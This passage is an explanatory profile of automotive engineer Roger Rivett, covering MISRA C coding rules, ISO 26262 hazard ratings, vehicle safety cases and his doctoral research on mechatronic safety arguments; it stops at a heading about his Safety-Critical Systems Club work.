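# Roger Rivett: a career in automotive functional safety

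## Who is Roger Rivett, and what does a functional safety specialist do?

Roger Rivett is a British automotive engineer who specialises in functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. He first worked in embedded software, the programs that run on a machine's control units, and later became Functional Safety Technical Specialist at the car maker Jaguar Land Rover. He helped write industry guidance through MISRA, a UK-founded collaboration of vehicle makers, suppliers and consultancies, and sat on the international committee for ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. He received an engineering doctorate from the University of York in 2018. His latest dated paper, from February 2025, is about self-driving vehicles.

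Rivett's career covers most of the period in which software came to control cars. Electronic control spread through road vehicles from the 1970s, starting with engine management and anti-lock brakes. In *The Challenge of Technological Change in the Automotive Industry* (2012), Rivett wrote that software-based control units delivered virtually all the functions of a modern luxury vehicle, after a ten-year "revolution" in the technology. The car industry had no international functional safety standard of its own until ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, so he and his colleagues had put software on the road without one for some three decades.

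### Why software needs its own kind of safety work

Safety in a purely mechanical machine mostly depends on keeping parts from breaking. Rivett explains in his doctoral thesis, *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework* (2018), that geometry and the physical properties of materials limit what a mechanical system can do. Such a system has few functions and modes of operation, and engineers know the physics well. A steel rod in a steering linkage can bend, wear or snap, but little else, so an engineer who makes it strong enough has dealt with most of the danger it poses. The industry therefore long regarded its ordinary quality techniques, such as building a part stronger than its expected load requires, as enough for safety too.

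Software fails because its instructions are wrong, not because it wears out, and it repeats the mistake every time the same conditions arise. MISRA's *Guidelines For The Use Of The C Language In Vehicle Based Software* (1998), which Rivett helped to write, give an example from C, a programming language widely used for vehicle control units. In C, a double equals sign compares two values, while a single one assigns a value. If a programmer means to test whether a speed reading equals zero but types only one equals sign, the program sets the stored reading to zero instead. The result is nearly always valid C, so the mistake can pass unnoticed into the finished program and every car that carries it. A more reliable processor would not prevent this, because no component has broken.

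Engineers call this a systematic fault, unlike a random fault such as a resistor burning out. Systematic faults can also arise before anyone writes code, for instance when a specification leaves out a situation that drivers will meet. A modern car has many places where they can occur. By Rivett's count, a premium vehicle in 2018 could have up to 100 electronic control units and typically 50 to 100 sensors and actuators (the devices that turn a command into movement), and different control units could affect the same physical behaviour through different actuators. When something goes wrong in such a car, there is often no single cause to find. He cites the Toyota recalls that began in 2009 as an example of that difficulty.

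In *Jaguar Land Rover*, an undated article for the British standards body BSI, Rivett explains from inside a car company that safety work used to concentrate on parts, tolerances and component failures. Engineers still attend to these, but a high-end car now depends so heavily on software that it will not move if the software loses power or its connection.

Engineers in other industries developed functional safety from the 1970s onwards. The general standard IEC 61508 set out an approach that any sector could adapt, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. In his conference talk *Technology, Society and Risk* (2008), Rivett called the automotive industry "a relative newcomer" that looked to established industries for a lead, but he found them still debating basic matters. His questions to the audience included how engineers can justify a claim that they have achieved an acceptable risk,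 and what a safety integrity level, IEC 61508's grade of rigour, means.

Functional safety has limits that a newcomer can easily miss. ISO 26262 excludes fire, electric shock, toxic substances and similar dangers unless a malfunction of the electronics directly causes them. It also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job without a fault. For example, the standard does not cover a camera that works as designed but cannot make out a pedestrian in low sun.

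### How engineers rate a hazard

Work on a new system starts with a description of what it does, what it connects to and how much force its actuators can exert. Engineers use this description to carry out a hazard analysis, in which they ask what the vehicle could do wrong if the system malfunctioned and how much harm might follow. They describe each hazard as the driver or a bystander would experience it, so "the steering turns by itself" is a hazard, and a wrong value in a memory cell is one possible cause of it. Some hazards have nothing to do with driving. For example, a powered tailgate can injure someone standing behind a parked car.

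How bad a hazard is depends on where the vehicle is at the time. The engineers therefore pair each hazard with an operational situation, such as motorway driving or parking, and rate every pair separately. Rivett sets out the underlying reasoning as a chain of probabilities:

P(harm) = P(fault) × P(hazard | fault) × P(harm | hazard)

The vertical bar means "given that". ISO 26262 takes the product of the first two terms to be 1, so engineers assume that the fault has happened and produced the hazard, and they estimate only what comes next. This suits software well, because a design error has no wear rate to measure in advance. It also prevents a team from lowering a hazard's rating by citing protective features that it has yet to build.

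The estimate uses three ratings. Severity is how serious the injuries from an accident would be, exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in the situation, and controllability is the chance that the driver or anyone else involved can prevent the harm.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
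| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal ones | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such rating) | High probability | (no such rating) |

A zero in any column ends the assessment. Otherwise, the combination gives either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding), or the label QM ("quality management"), which means the ordinary quality process is enough.

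If a car's steering turns by itself at motorway speed, the car can swerve out of its lane and kill someone, so severity is S3. Exposure is E4 because drivers spend a good deal of time on motorways, and controllability is C3 because hardly anyone could correct the swerve in time. The result is ASIL D, which no other combination in the scheme reaches. If the same fault occurred in a situation that drivers rarely meet, perhaps on a mountain road with an unfenced drop, and severity and controllability stayed the same, exposure would fall to E2 and the result would be ASIL B.

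The standard expects roughly a factor of ten between neighbouring exposure ratings, so a situation about a hundred times rarer has lowered the level by two steps. Better controllability also lowers the level. If most drivers could hold the car on the motorway (C2), the first case would drop from D to C. A safety requirement that covers several situations takes the highest level among them, so a manufacturer cannot build the steering to level B just because the mountain road case is rated B.

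The letters are less exact than they look, because they depend on judgement. ISO 26262 illustrates the ratings with examples but does not define them further, so two competent teams could disagree about whether a situation is E3 or E4. Controllability is especially hard to rate because car makers know so little about who will be driving. Rivett points out that aircraft and rail crews train throughout their careers, whereas most motorists never take another test after their first, so a manufacturer has to assume a wide range of ability.

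Once the ratings are settled, the engineers write a safety goal for each hazardous situation. In the steering example, the goal might be that the steering must never apply a force the driver has not asked for. The engineers then decide what the system must do to meet that goal, perhaps detect a mismatch between the driver's input and the motor's output and switch the motor off. Next, they assign that task to particular sensors, circuits and software, each of which inherits requirements with an ASIL. The higher the ASIL, the more stringent the methods of design, analysis and testing. Finally, the team tests the safety goals on a representative vehicle.

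All of this work has to produce a safety case that somebody else can examine. A safety case consists of evidence, such as test results and design analyses, and a safety argument, which is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe.

Much of the evidence comes from other departments. The trade publisher Automotive IQ took the headline of its June 2015 interview with Rivett from this part of the job: *"Getting cross-department cooperation is critical." Functional Safety at Jaguar Land Rover* (2015).

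### The career in order of date

The fullest account of Rivett's early working life is *Roger Rivett biography* (2009), a single paragraph that accompanied a London seminar of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, on 3 December 2009. It credits him with over 28 years in the automotive industry, working on real-time software (software that must respond within a fixed time) for embedded systems. He worked particularly on chassis systems, which include brakes and suspension, and on the powertrain (the engine and transmission). His roles included software developer, project leader, quality manager and functional safety technical specialist.

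Rivett seems to have started around 1981, counting back from the seminar. The biography gives no starting date, and if the organisers reused an older text, he began earlier. The order of his roles suggests he moved from writing code to judging it, although the roles are undated. He was certainly in the specialist's post by the end of 2009, more than a year before ISO 26262 came out.

The earliest dated document that names Rivett's employer is the MISRA guide to C of April 1998, whose acknowledgements list "Roger Rivett, Rover Group Ltd" among seven contributors. Rover Group was a British car maker that then included Land Rover. Nothing shows when he joined it. Another engineer, Ashworth (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, recalls working on engine management at Rover between 1986 and 1990. The programmers wrote in assembler, a language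 one step above the processor's own instructions. Ashworth remembers the management as "very progressive", with an interest in static analysis (checking code for errors without running it) and in strict control of software versions. Rivett may or may not have been there then, but the post suggests that the firm that sent him to MISRA had cared about such discipline for years.

BMW, which owned Rover Group, broke it up in 2000 and sold Land Rover to Ford, which already owned Jaguar. Rivett next appears in a photograph of a launch in Birmingham on 20 October 2004, captioned "R. Rivet Jaguar" in Phaedrus Systems' online *MISRA-C:Gallery*. The gallery's caption for a 2013 group photograph gives his employer as Jaguar Land Rover. The captions were added later and misspell his name in two different ways, so they are weaker evidence than a title page.

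The Automotive IQ interview, dated 16 June 2015, is firmer evidence. It gives his post as Functional Safety Technical Specialist at Jaguar Land Rover and describes him as a long-time member of the ISO 26262 committee. Automotive IQ spoke to him at a conference on the standard in Berlin. Scheffel's *Interview with Roger Rivett about ISO 26262*, an undated page from the same publisher, credits him with a leading role in the publisher's functional safety conferences as both presenter and adviser.

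He was still at the company in June 2018, when he submitted his Doctor of Engineering thesis to York's computer science department. If the inferred starting date is right, he had been in the industry for about 37 years by then. His research, on extending the safety argument from a system's electronics to the mechanical parts they control, came directly from his job. In the acknowledgements, Rivett thanks his manager, Ged Lancaster, for letting him spend "so much company time" on it, and his team for standing in for him. Jaguar Land Rover staff also took part in his case studies. His supervisors were Tim Kelly and Ibrahim Habli.

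No dated source gives his job title for almost six years after that, though his name still appears. In 2022 he published a report, hosted by the University of York, on models of the public road transport system. In October of that year Hampton, Rivett and colleagues (2022) wrote *How Do I Get Into Safety* for the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the UK professional network for system safety. According to the abstract, careers are hard to plan because training, organisation and job all have to line up, and sometimes it is a matter of "being in the right place at the right time".

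MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), which Rivett wrote with four others, gives his next job title as "Independent Functional Safety Specialist" and lists a company for each of his co-authors. He had therefore left Jaguar Land Rover, or at least no longer represented it, at some point between June 2018 and April 2024. The biography, acknowledgements and captions that date the rest of his career do not give the year he left, his first degree or any employer before Rover Group, and they do not mention a retirement. He was still publishing in February 2025, when *The Bigger Picture of Safety on Roads* (2025), written with his MISRA colleagues Monkhouse and Blackburn, appeared.

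## What part did he play in MISRA and ISO 26262?

Rivett's name appears in MISRA's first publication, from November 1994, and he was on the ISO 26262 committee in June 2015. Between those dates, the car industry moved from voluntary advice written by a group of firms in Britain to an international standard. His work for MISRA is better documented because MISRA names its contributors, while ISO credits only the committee.

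### MISRA's first guidelines

In the early 1990s the UK government noticed that companies were starting to use computers in machines that could hurt people. It funded a research programme, SafeIT, to study what this meant for different industries, while engineers were doing the early work on what became IEC 61508. According to Phaedrus Systems' *MISRA-Guidelines and the early hisory of MISRA*, MISRA began as one of the SafeIT projects, and the car industry shared the cost. MISRA stood for Motor Industry Software Reliability Association.

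Eight companies controlled the project, including Ford, Jaguar, Lotus and Rover Group. They surveyed existing practice in their own and other industries, then set up eight subgroups on subjects such as testing, human error and buying software from subcontractors. In November 1994 they published *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software*, which covered software from planning to maintenance. They wanted to help car makers and their suppliers produce safe, reliable software by agreed methods. The guidelines were voluntary. Bob Malcolm, who coordinated the government's research programme, argued in a foreword that this had encouraged MISRA to offer "genuine benefits for their users, rather than burdensome restrictions".

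*Automotive Software Engineering Using the MISRA Guidelines* (Ward and Kendall, 2000) describes one early user, a British car maker buying an electronic system from an American supplier. In November 2000, ISO published the guidelines as technical report 15497, *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software*, changing little apart from some references. A technical report only provides information, and a committee can approve one by a simple majority, whereas an international standard needs approval from 75% of the national bodies that vote. ISO's adoption therefore gave MISRA's advice an international platform but did not make it binding.

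### A safer subset of C

Public funding ended in 1995, but the members decided to carry on. Their next major publication grew out of a recommendation in the 1994 guidelines that programmers use a restricted part of a standardised language. Ford and Land Rover were each writing in-house rules for C at the time. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) recounts that the consortium decided a common set would serve the industry better. It published the first edition of MISRA C in April 1998, with 127 rules.

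In the 1998 edition, MISRA said that other languages, such as Ada and Modula 2, were generally better suited than C to safety-related systems and deserved serious consideration. For many of the processors in cars, however, the only alternative to C was assembly language, which MISRA thought no better. C programs are small and fast partly because they generally do not check for errors such as division by zero while they run. The C standard also lists 201 points on which a program's behaviour may vary, so the same code can behave differently depending on the compiler.

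MISRA C removes or limits the features most likely to cause trouble. Rule 59, for example, concerns the braces that group statements together. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
if (fault_found)
    warning_lamp = ON;
    steering_motor = OFF;
```

A programmer wrote the first two lines, and a colleague added the third a year later. The indentation suggests that both actions depend on the fault. But C ignores indentation, and without braces the "if" applies only to the next statement. The program therefore turns the steering motor off whether or not there is a fault. Rule 59 requires braces around the conditional part even when it is a single statement, so that anyone who adds a line can see where it belongs.

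Rule 70 forbids a function (a named block of code) from calling itself, either directly or through other functions. Each call uses some working memory, called the stack, until the function finishes, so a function that keeps calling itself uses more and more. A control unit that runs out of stack can fail while the car is moving, and unless the programmer controls such calls very tightly, nobody can work out in advance the most stack the program could need. The 2012 edition keeps the rule as Rule 17.2. In *MISRA Compliance for XEN project*, Ward (2020) uses it as an example of a rule that a checker can test only by looking at the whole program. David Ward, a long-standing colleague of Rivett's at MISRA, works for the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA.

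Programmers sometimes have good reason to break a MISRA C rule. For instance, software may have to turn a plain number into a memory address to reach a piece of hardware, although MISRA C advises against this. Bagnara and colleagues say that a rule means "This is dangerous", so a programmer may break it only where doing so is necessary and safe, and where a colleague can quickly be convinced of both. For the stricter rules, the team must record and approve each exception, called a deviation.

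This reliance on judgement makes compliance harder to establish than many companies assume. Ward reports that as an assessor he frequently meets teams that have bought a checking tool, cleared its messages and concluded that they comply. The edition he discusses has 156 rules, but a tool could in theory always determine compliance with only 119 of them. It also has 17 directives, which may depend on information outside the code, such as the design.

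Full compliance with MISRA C would still leave most of the safety work to do. Phaedrus Systems' *MISRA-C:2004 the C for Safety Critical Systems* compares a firm that relies on the rules alone to someone who orders a big burger and large fries and feels healthy because the cola is diet. MISRA had made the same point in 1998, when it called language issues "only a small part" of developing software.

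### Rivett's roles in MISRA

The 1994 guidelines acknowledge 39 contributors, including Rivett. The list does not include their employers or what each person worked on, so it shows only that he took part from the beginning.

Rivett was one of the seven writers of the 1998 edition of MISRA C. He and Paul Edwards worked for Rover Group, and two of the other writers worked for Visteon, then part of Ford. That fits the account of two companies merging their in-house rules. Rivett may have helped write Rover's in-house rules, but nothing confirms it, and MISRA does not attribute individual rules to anyone.

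By October 2004 Rivett was chairman of the MISRA steering group, according to a photo caption in the Phaedrus Systems gallery. The photo is from the launch of MISRA C:2004, and the caption names him as "Roger River", a member of the 1998 team. It must mean Rivett, because he was the only Roger in that team. His post covered more than the C guidelines, since the steering group, now called the steering committee, manages the whole MISRA collaboration.

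MISRA (2004) thanks the new edition's eight writers, including Andrew Burnard of Land Rover, and many reviewers, but Rivett is not among them. The writers dropped 15 of the original rules and split or clarified others, for a total of 142. They also changed "vehicle based software" in the title to "critical systems", because engineers in aerospace, medicine and other fields had adopted the rules. Only half the delegates at a MISRA C forum around that time came from the car industry. According to Ward's *MISRA 25th Anniversary*, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later based the C coding standard for its Mars rover missions on MISRA's guidelines.

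Rivett also appears in the gallery's photograph from the last MISRA C:2012 meeting, in 2013. The caption again lists him as steering group chairman, separately from "the 10 principal authors", so it is no evidence that he wrote that edition. It also credits the ten with MISRA C:2004, so its writer probably copied the wording from the earlier photograph, and it is not strong evidence that Rivett was still chairman.

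### From IEC 61508 to ISO 26262

MISRA had intended its 1994 guidelines to last about ten years and to bridge the gap until IEC 61508 was ready. That general standard came out in seven parts between 1998 and 2000, but it left questions about cars unresolved. The 1994 guidelines had already set out how cars differ from other products that depend on software. Car makers build them in large numbers, so no two are quite identical. Their mechanical parts wear, and the maker cannot be sure that owners will maintain them. Drivers have little or no training, so engineers must ask whether an ordinary person could still control the vehicle after a failure.

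ISO 26262 covers that last question with its controllability rating. It also sets requirements for how customers and suppliers work together, which matter because one company often designs a system that another puts in a car. MISRA had a subgroup dedicated to subcontracting more than a decade earlier.

The ISO subcommittee that adopted MISRA's guidelines in 2000 later prepared ISO 26262. A draft appeared in 2009. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2011), came out that November and applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), replaced it that December. It added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, and gave more guidance on semiconductors and on analysing software for safety.

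The 2018 edition is still current in December 2026, but its successor has reached the draft stage. *AUE/32/1*, BSI's page for the British committee that follows this work, lists parts 7, 8 and 9 as open for public comment from 14 October 2026. The international ballot on part 8 began the same day and runs into January 2027. Ward (2024), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, expected publication in the last quarter of 2027 but warned that the date could change.

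Rivett was on the ISO 26262 committee during the revision that led to the 2018 edition. In 2015, Automotive IQ interviewed him about the difficulties of updating the standard and the effect on relations with suppliers. ISO doesn't name individual authors, so the published text doesn't show which parts he influenced.

### His public views on standards

In November 2005, six years before ISO 26262 appeared, Rivett spoke at a London-based engineering institution's seminar on safety assurance. The abstract of his talk, *Automotive safety assurance* (Rivett, 2005), lists his subjects without giving his conclusions. They include public attitudes to risk, MISRA, IEC 61508 and the ISO working group that was developing the new standard. He also covered the US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which, unlike the technical standards that the industry develops for itself, are legal requirements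 that a manufacturer must meet to sell a car in the United States. The talk also dealt with how engineers wrote and tested software, including tools that generate code automatically and tests that connect a real control unit to a simulated vehicle.

The 2015 interview opens with the question of what is critical to success in working with ISO 26262, and the headline gives Rivett's answer as cooperation between departments. Only the opening is public, so his reasons are unavailable. One possible reason is that functional safety depends, as ISO notes, on production, servicing and management as well as design, and a safety specialist does not usually run any of those departments.

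Rivett makes his fullest case for common standards in the undated article for BSI. He calls functional safety standards "a universal language" that everyone in the industry and its supply chains can understand, and says they let companies compete on equal terms. Because drivers cross borders, he argues, the standards for cars' software and connections should be the same on both sides. He wants the main interested parties in every country to help develop the standards, so that the requirements are neither too weak nor more burdensome than necessary.

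A shared vocabulary helps when a car maker in one country orders a steering system from a supplier in another. If both use ISO 26262, "ASIL D" refers to the same set of requirements for both. But Ward observed in 2024 that, after nearly twenty years of industry work on the standard, companies still differed in how they understood and applied it. Some used the term ASIL without proper context, and some treated the standard as a checklist.

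In his article, Rivett also acknowledges that standards must keep evolving with the technology, and that connected and driverless cars make this harder. He asks how well a connected car should resist hackers, and points out that if nobody can break into the car's systems, the driver or a rescuer may also find it difficult to override a safety system that malfunctions in an emergency.

The industry has dealt with such questions largely by writing more standards. ISO/SAE 21434 covers malicious attacks, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system behaves as its designers intended. Documents on artificial intelligence and automated driving followed in 2024 and 2025. Ward asks what engineers should do when standards' requirements conflict, and Rivett's example of the car that nobody can override shows how such a conflict might arise.

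Newer designs also make it harder to apply ISO 26262's basic unit of analysis, the "item". An item originally meant a recognisable system such as the brakes or the steering, but the boundaries between items are less clear when a few central computers run many functions. Revising the standard to deal with such changes is slow. The second edition came seven years after the first, and the third will have taken about nine if it arrives in late 2027, as Ward expected.

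## What did his research say a vehicle safety case should show?

ISO 26262 requires a safety case for any system with a safety goal at ASIL B or above, but it gives engineers little help in writing one. Its clause on safety cases requires only that the safety case compile the documents a team produces during development. In February 2014, more than two years after the first edition appeared, an engineer on a system safety mailing list took this to mean that the documents themselves were the safety case and that nobody had to write an argument. The safety researcher Graydon (2014), in *Safety Case Standards and Experience*, replied that the standard's binding definitions describe a safety case as an argument, so a team that doesn't write one does not conform. Graydon had the stronger argument, but the exchange shows how easily a careful reader could miss the requirement.

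The standard also does not specify how an assessor should judge the argument. Rivett worked on both problems from 2010 onwards, often with Ibrahim Habli of the University of York.

### Reasons as well as documents

*Model-Based Assurance for Justifying Automotive Functional Safety* (Habli, Ibarra and colleagues, 2010), written while ISO 26262 was still a draft, addressed one part of the safety case, the functional safety concept. This is the plan for meeting the safety goals at the level of the whole vehicle, for example by detecting a fault, warning the driver and limiting the speed. The team, which included Rivett, used models of the design to derive safety requirements systematically, so that the safety case could explain why those requirements reduce the risk from each hazard to an acceptable level. Their worked example was an air suspension system, a subject Rivett returned to in his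 thesis.

Palin, Ward and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *ISO 26262 safety cases*, two months before the standard came out, that car makers had never formally had to write an explicit safety case. Compliance with regulations and standards had served as an implicit one. Rivett and his three co-authors proposed reusable templates for arguments about both compliance and assurance. A company demonstrates compliance by showing that it did what the standard requires, whereas assurance is justified confidence that the product is safe. They drew the templates in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which claims branch down to the evidence for them. For reasons of confidentiality, they did not fill the templates in from real projects, so readers could not check a real argument.

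In *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (2013), Birch, Rivett and colleagues went further into what an assessor should look for. They observed that every system developed to ISO 26262 shares the same outline argument, which runs step by step from the hazards and safety goals down to the hardware and software requirements. A safety case that only writes out this outline repeats the standard, and would look much the same for a steering system as for a powered tailgate. The reason each step is enough to satisfy the one above it differs between products.

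Their example is an electric car that accelerates unexpectedly while the driver is manoeuvring slowly among pedestrians, a hazard they rated ASIL B. The safety goal allows the car to exceed the acceleration the driver asked for by 1.5 m/s² for up to one second. An assessor could fairly ask why any unwanted acceleration is acceptable. At that limit, the car would gain 5.4 km/h and travel an extra 0.75 m in that second, and the authors argue that the driver could still slow down and stop before hitting anyone. To support such a claim, a team can rate the behaviour the goal still allows as though it were a new hazard. If the rating is QM, the goal has dealt with the unreasonable risk.

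The team then has to explain why the design meets the goal. In the example, the controller compares two independent sensors on the accelerator pedal and checks its own request for torque (turning force) against the pedal position. The power inverter, which feeds the motor, checks the power it supplies against that request. If a check fails, the electronics cap the output at a fixed value low enough to meet the goal. Writing this down also shows that the explanation assumes excess torque is the only way this system could break the goal, which somebody should test.

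Companies typically already had the failure analyses, requirements databases and test reports. But the explanation of how they fitted together was often only in the engineers' heads, and assessors had to get it through long interviews. With a written argument, an assessor can question the reasoning behind a safety goal before anyone has designed the hardware, when changes cost less. Birch and colleagues base these claims on their own experience and do not compare projects with and without such arguments. They also admit that many real safety cases were bulky, repetitive and mostly about process.

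### The mechanical parts that the argument leaves out

A mechatronic system combines mechanical parts with the electrical and electronic (E/E) system that controls them. An air suspension, for example, has a compressor, pipes and air springs as well as a control unit. ISO 26262 lets engineers assign a safety requirement to the mechanical parts, but the safety case only has to record that they did so. For the E/E system, the safety case has to show that the finished components meet the requirement and that the team worked with the rigour required by the ASIL.

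In his doctoral thesis, Rivett is concerned that no one has to justify the safety of the whole system, although its mechanical and electrical/electronic (E/E) halves depend on each other. Software may, for instance, detect wear in a mechanical part and act before the part breaks. He does not suggest that mechanical engineers do poor work. Car makers already develop the two halves together, but informally. Rivett set out to test whether one safety argument could cover both, using evidence that the mechanical and E/E engineers already produce.

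He first needed a description of the design to base the argument on, and found no suitable one in the literature. A hierarchy from abstract to concrete did not work, because the mechanical and E/E designs branch off at the same level and then develop separately. He therefore divided the work into units. He called each one a Pars (plural Partes), Latin for "part", because engineers already use "part" and "component" in several senses. The boundaries between Partes can follow those between departments, companies or technologies.

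Every Pars has the same structure. A team receives a description of what the design must do, chooses standards and technologies, produces a design and verifies that it has the required properties. The team then either has the physical parts made or passes requirements on to another Pars. The accompanying piece of safety argument makes four claims:

- The description the team received is complete and correct.
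- Each piece of design work followed the chosen process and has the required properties.
- Each physical part also followed its process and has the required properties.
- Every other team that needs updated information has received it.

Five Partes were enough to describe an E/E system as ISO 26262 understands it. For a mechatronic system, Rivett used seven:

| Pars | What the engineers settle |
|---|---|
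| 1. Item definition and hazard analysis | What the system does, its hazards and its safety goals |
| 2. Mechatronic functional safety concept | How the vehicle should respond to faults |
| 3. Mechatronic technical safety concept | Which requirements fall to the mechanical parts, which to the E/E system, and how the two connect |
| 4. E/E technical safety concept | How the E/E system meets its share |
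| 5. Hardware design | The electronic circuits |
| 6. Software design | The programs |
| 7. Mechanical design | The mechanical parts |

The third and seventh are the additions. When the work is divided, two teams may each meet their requirements with a design that also does something extra, and the extras may combine into behaviour that nobody wanted. Rivett concedes that the Pars approach does not remove this known danger, which affects any method that builds a whole from separately designed pieces.

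### One safety goal of an air suspension

The test case was an existing suspension with an air spring at each of the car's four corners. The system adds or releases air to keep the body level, lower it so people can get in easily, or raise it for rough ground. If the car goes too fast at its off-road height, the system lowers it automatically.

A raised car rolls over more easily, so the first safety goal in Pars 1 is that this reduced resistance to rolling over must not put occupants or other road users at unacceptable risk. The hazard analysis rated this goal ASIL C. The argument at this stage has to show that the team considered all the hazards and driving situations, rated them consistently and covered them with safety goals.

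In Pars 2, engineers decide what should happen when something fails. For example, if the car is stuck at its off-road height, the suspension ignores requests to change height and alerts the car's other systems. Stability control goes to its most sensitive setting, and the driver cannot turn it off. A red warning shows a maximum speed, and a chime sounds if the car reaches it. The argument needs to show that these measures are enough, even though some of them work only if the driver slows down.

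Pars 3 divides the requirements between the mechanical parts and the E/E system. An interface specification covers the valves, relay and pump, where the two meet. The engineers have to settle these details together, because an actuator's size affects the current its circuit must supply and how quickly the software must respond.

Up to this point, the same reasoning applies to both halves. The requirements on circuits and software then keep their ASIL C rating, and Parts 4 to 6 of ISO 26262 set out the rigour required at that level. An ASIL doesn't apply to a pipe or a spring, so in Part 7 the mechanical engineers need another way to decide how careful to be.

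Rivett found one in "special characteristics", a label that the car industry's quality standard already requires for features a product needs to work safely and properly. Engineers usually identify them through a design failure mode and effects analysis (DFMEA). A team lists how each function of a part could fail, the effects and causes of each failure, and the design rules or tests that should prevent or detect it. The team then rates severity, likelihood and ease of detection from 1 to 10. Rivett reversed the usual order, so that the hazard analysis would set the special characteristic and the DFMEA team would act on it.

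To do this he separated two meanings of ASIL, the risk before any protection and the rigour that the risk calls for. He put the risk on a five-step scale, where each step corresponds to QM or an ASIL for the E/E system and to a numbered special characteristic for the mechanical parts. ASIL C is the fourth step. If a blocked pipe could hold the car at its off-road height, the DFMEA team would rank the severity at 10, even if it might otherwise have chosen a lower rank, because the fault breaks a safety requirement. Special characteristic 4 would then determine how strong the preventive measures and tests had to be. If the team found a danger to the vehicle that Pars 1 had missed, it would send the danger back to Pars 1 for rating.

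Mechanical engineers could instead use reliability figures, which they know well. Rivett decided against this because functional safety does not set a target probability for a safety goal, and because a wrong requirement can matter as much as a random breakage. But he did not work out what each special characteristic would require. Much work therefore remains, since a designer cannot use the number 4 until somebody defines it. He suggested starting from how engineers already treat brakes and steering, then adjusting with experience.

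### What the engineers told him

The scheme relies on DFMEA to supply good evidence. Between February and July 2015, Rivett interviewed 16 people at Jaguar Land Rover for about an hour each about how they used it. They were seven quality engineers, five senior specialists in Six Sigma (a quality improvement method), three other engineers and a quality manager. Fifteen of the 16 agreed that one purpose of a DFMEA is to prevent injury, which suited his plan. Thirteen agreed that deciding when a DFMEA is complete is a matter of judgement.

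Most thought DFMEA effective, although many meant that it could be if people applied it properly. They knew it missed problems it should have found. Several said nobody systematically traced faults in service back to the point where the DFMEA should have caught them, so even its daily users had no objective measure of how often it failed.

They gave many reasons for the misses. Teams lacked time, training or the right members, or began so late that the engineers believed there was nothing left to find. Teams also struggled with the interfaces between systems, which is worrying because the scheme was meant to bring out interactions between mechanical parts and electronics. Some did not review their suppliers' analyses. Others took the reasoning too far, such as by giving a screw a severity of 10 because it could fall from a sun visor into the driver's lap, distract the driver and cause a crash.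 Senior staff had reviewed one DFMEA and considered it a good example, but the component later had many faults in service because the team had overlooked ways customers would use it.

One finding relevant to special characteristics concerns the company's existing label for failures with a severity of 9 or 10. Some participants gave these failures top priority, but most said the label did not affect how they judged whether the preventive measures and tests were sufficient. A new set of labels could have as little effect unless each came with definite requirements. Rivett concluded that DFMEA could provide the evidence he needed, but only with strong governance. He also acknowledged mistakes in his questionnaire, including a question about a "prevention" score that DFMEA does not have.

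Rivett held a second, smaller set of interviews on whether the Partes were practical. He could speak only to people who had worked on the suspension and were still at the company, and he showed them a simplified version. Both mechanical and E/E staff recognised their work in it and preferred it to current practice, which had no explicit description of the whole system. Some doubted that all the documents would be available, and the diagram did not show how the different teams' work interacts.

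In the suspension trial, Rivett wrote out the safety argument for only three of the scheme's seven parts and a single hazardous event, after the engineers had finished the design. He found nothing that a project could not in principle document, though this project had not documented everything. The three parts did not include mechanical design, an omission he calls "particularly serious", and no mechanical specialist had reviewed his description of that work. The thesis therefore shows how an argument for a whole mechatronic system could be organised, but it does not test the part that was meant to be new. Its close fit with ISO 26262 is also weak support because, as Rivett admits, such a fit is unsurprising from someone who had spent years writing and applying the standard.

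### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Even when the argument is complete, the value of a safety case is open to question. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, one of whom supervised Rivett, concludes that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. Much of it comes from interviews, in which people report on their own work, and from accounts of individual projects. Safety cases cost money that a company could spend on other safety work, and some critics think that detailed, prescriptive standards would be a better use of it. Confirmation bias is another credible objection, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook signs that it is not.

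Rivett's research cannot show whether cars with better safety cases have fewer dangerous faults, because none of it measures this. Habli and colleagues distinguish a case study in its natural industrial setting from one that merely illustrates a method, which they say has "no external validity". The electric car and suspension studies are closer to illustrations. The DFMEA interviews describe what engineers in a real company did and where they had difficulty, and the three authors want more research of that kind. However, the interviews concern a source of evidence for safety cases, not the effect of having one.

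The 2013 paper offers a partial answer by explaining how a safety case might help. Engineers who have to write down their reasons discover unchecked assumptions early enough to change the design. Researchers could test this by counting the assumptions discovered and the resulting design changes, without waiting years for accident figures. The thesis also addresses the complaint about cost by reusing analyses that car makers already pay for, although its interviews show that the quality of those analyses varies.

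The benefit may also depend on how unfamiliar the system is. Habli and colleagues suggest, as a plausible hypothesis, that a clearer and more rigorous argument would do very little for the wheel-brake software of an ordinary aircraft, but would reduce safety incidents in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If cars follow the same pattern, an established air suspension is one of the harder systems on which to show that a safety case is worth its cost.

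## What has he contributed through the Safety-Critical Systems Club, and what does he say about self-driving vehicles?

Rivett's thesis dealt with the safety argument for a single vehicle system. Since then he has worked, mostly with MISRA colleagues, on how vehicles, drivers, roads and laws together keep people safe, and on what changes when a computer does the driving. He has presented part of that work through the SCSC, where he also held office for five years.

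### His work for the Club

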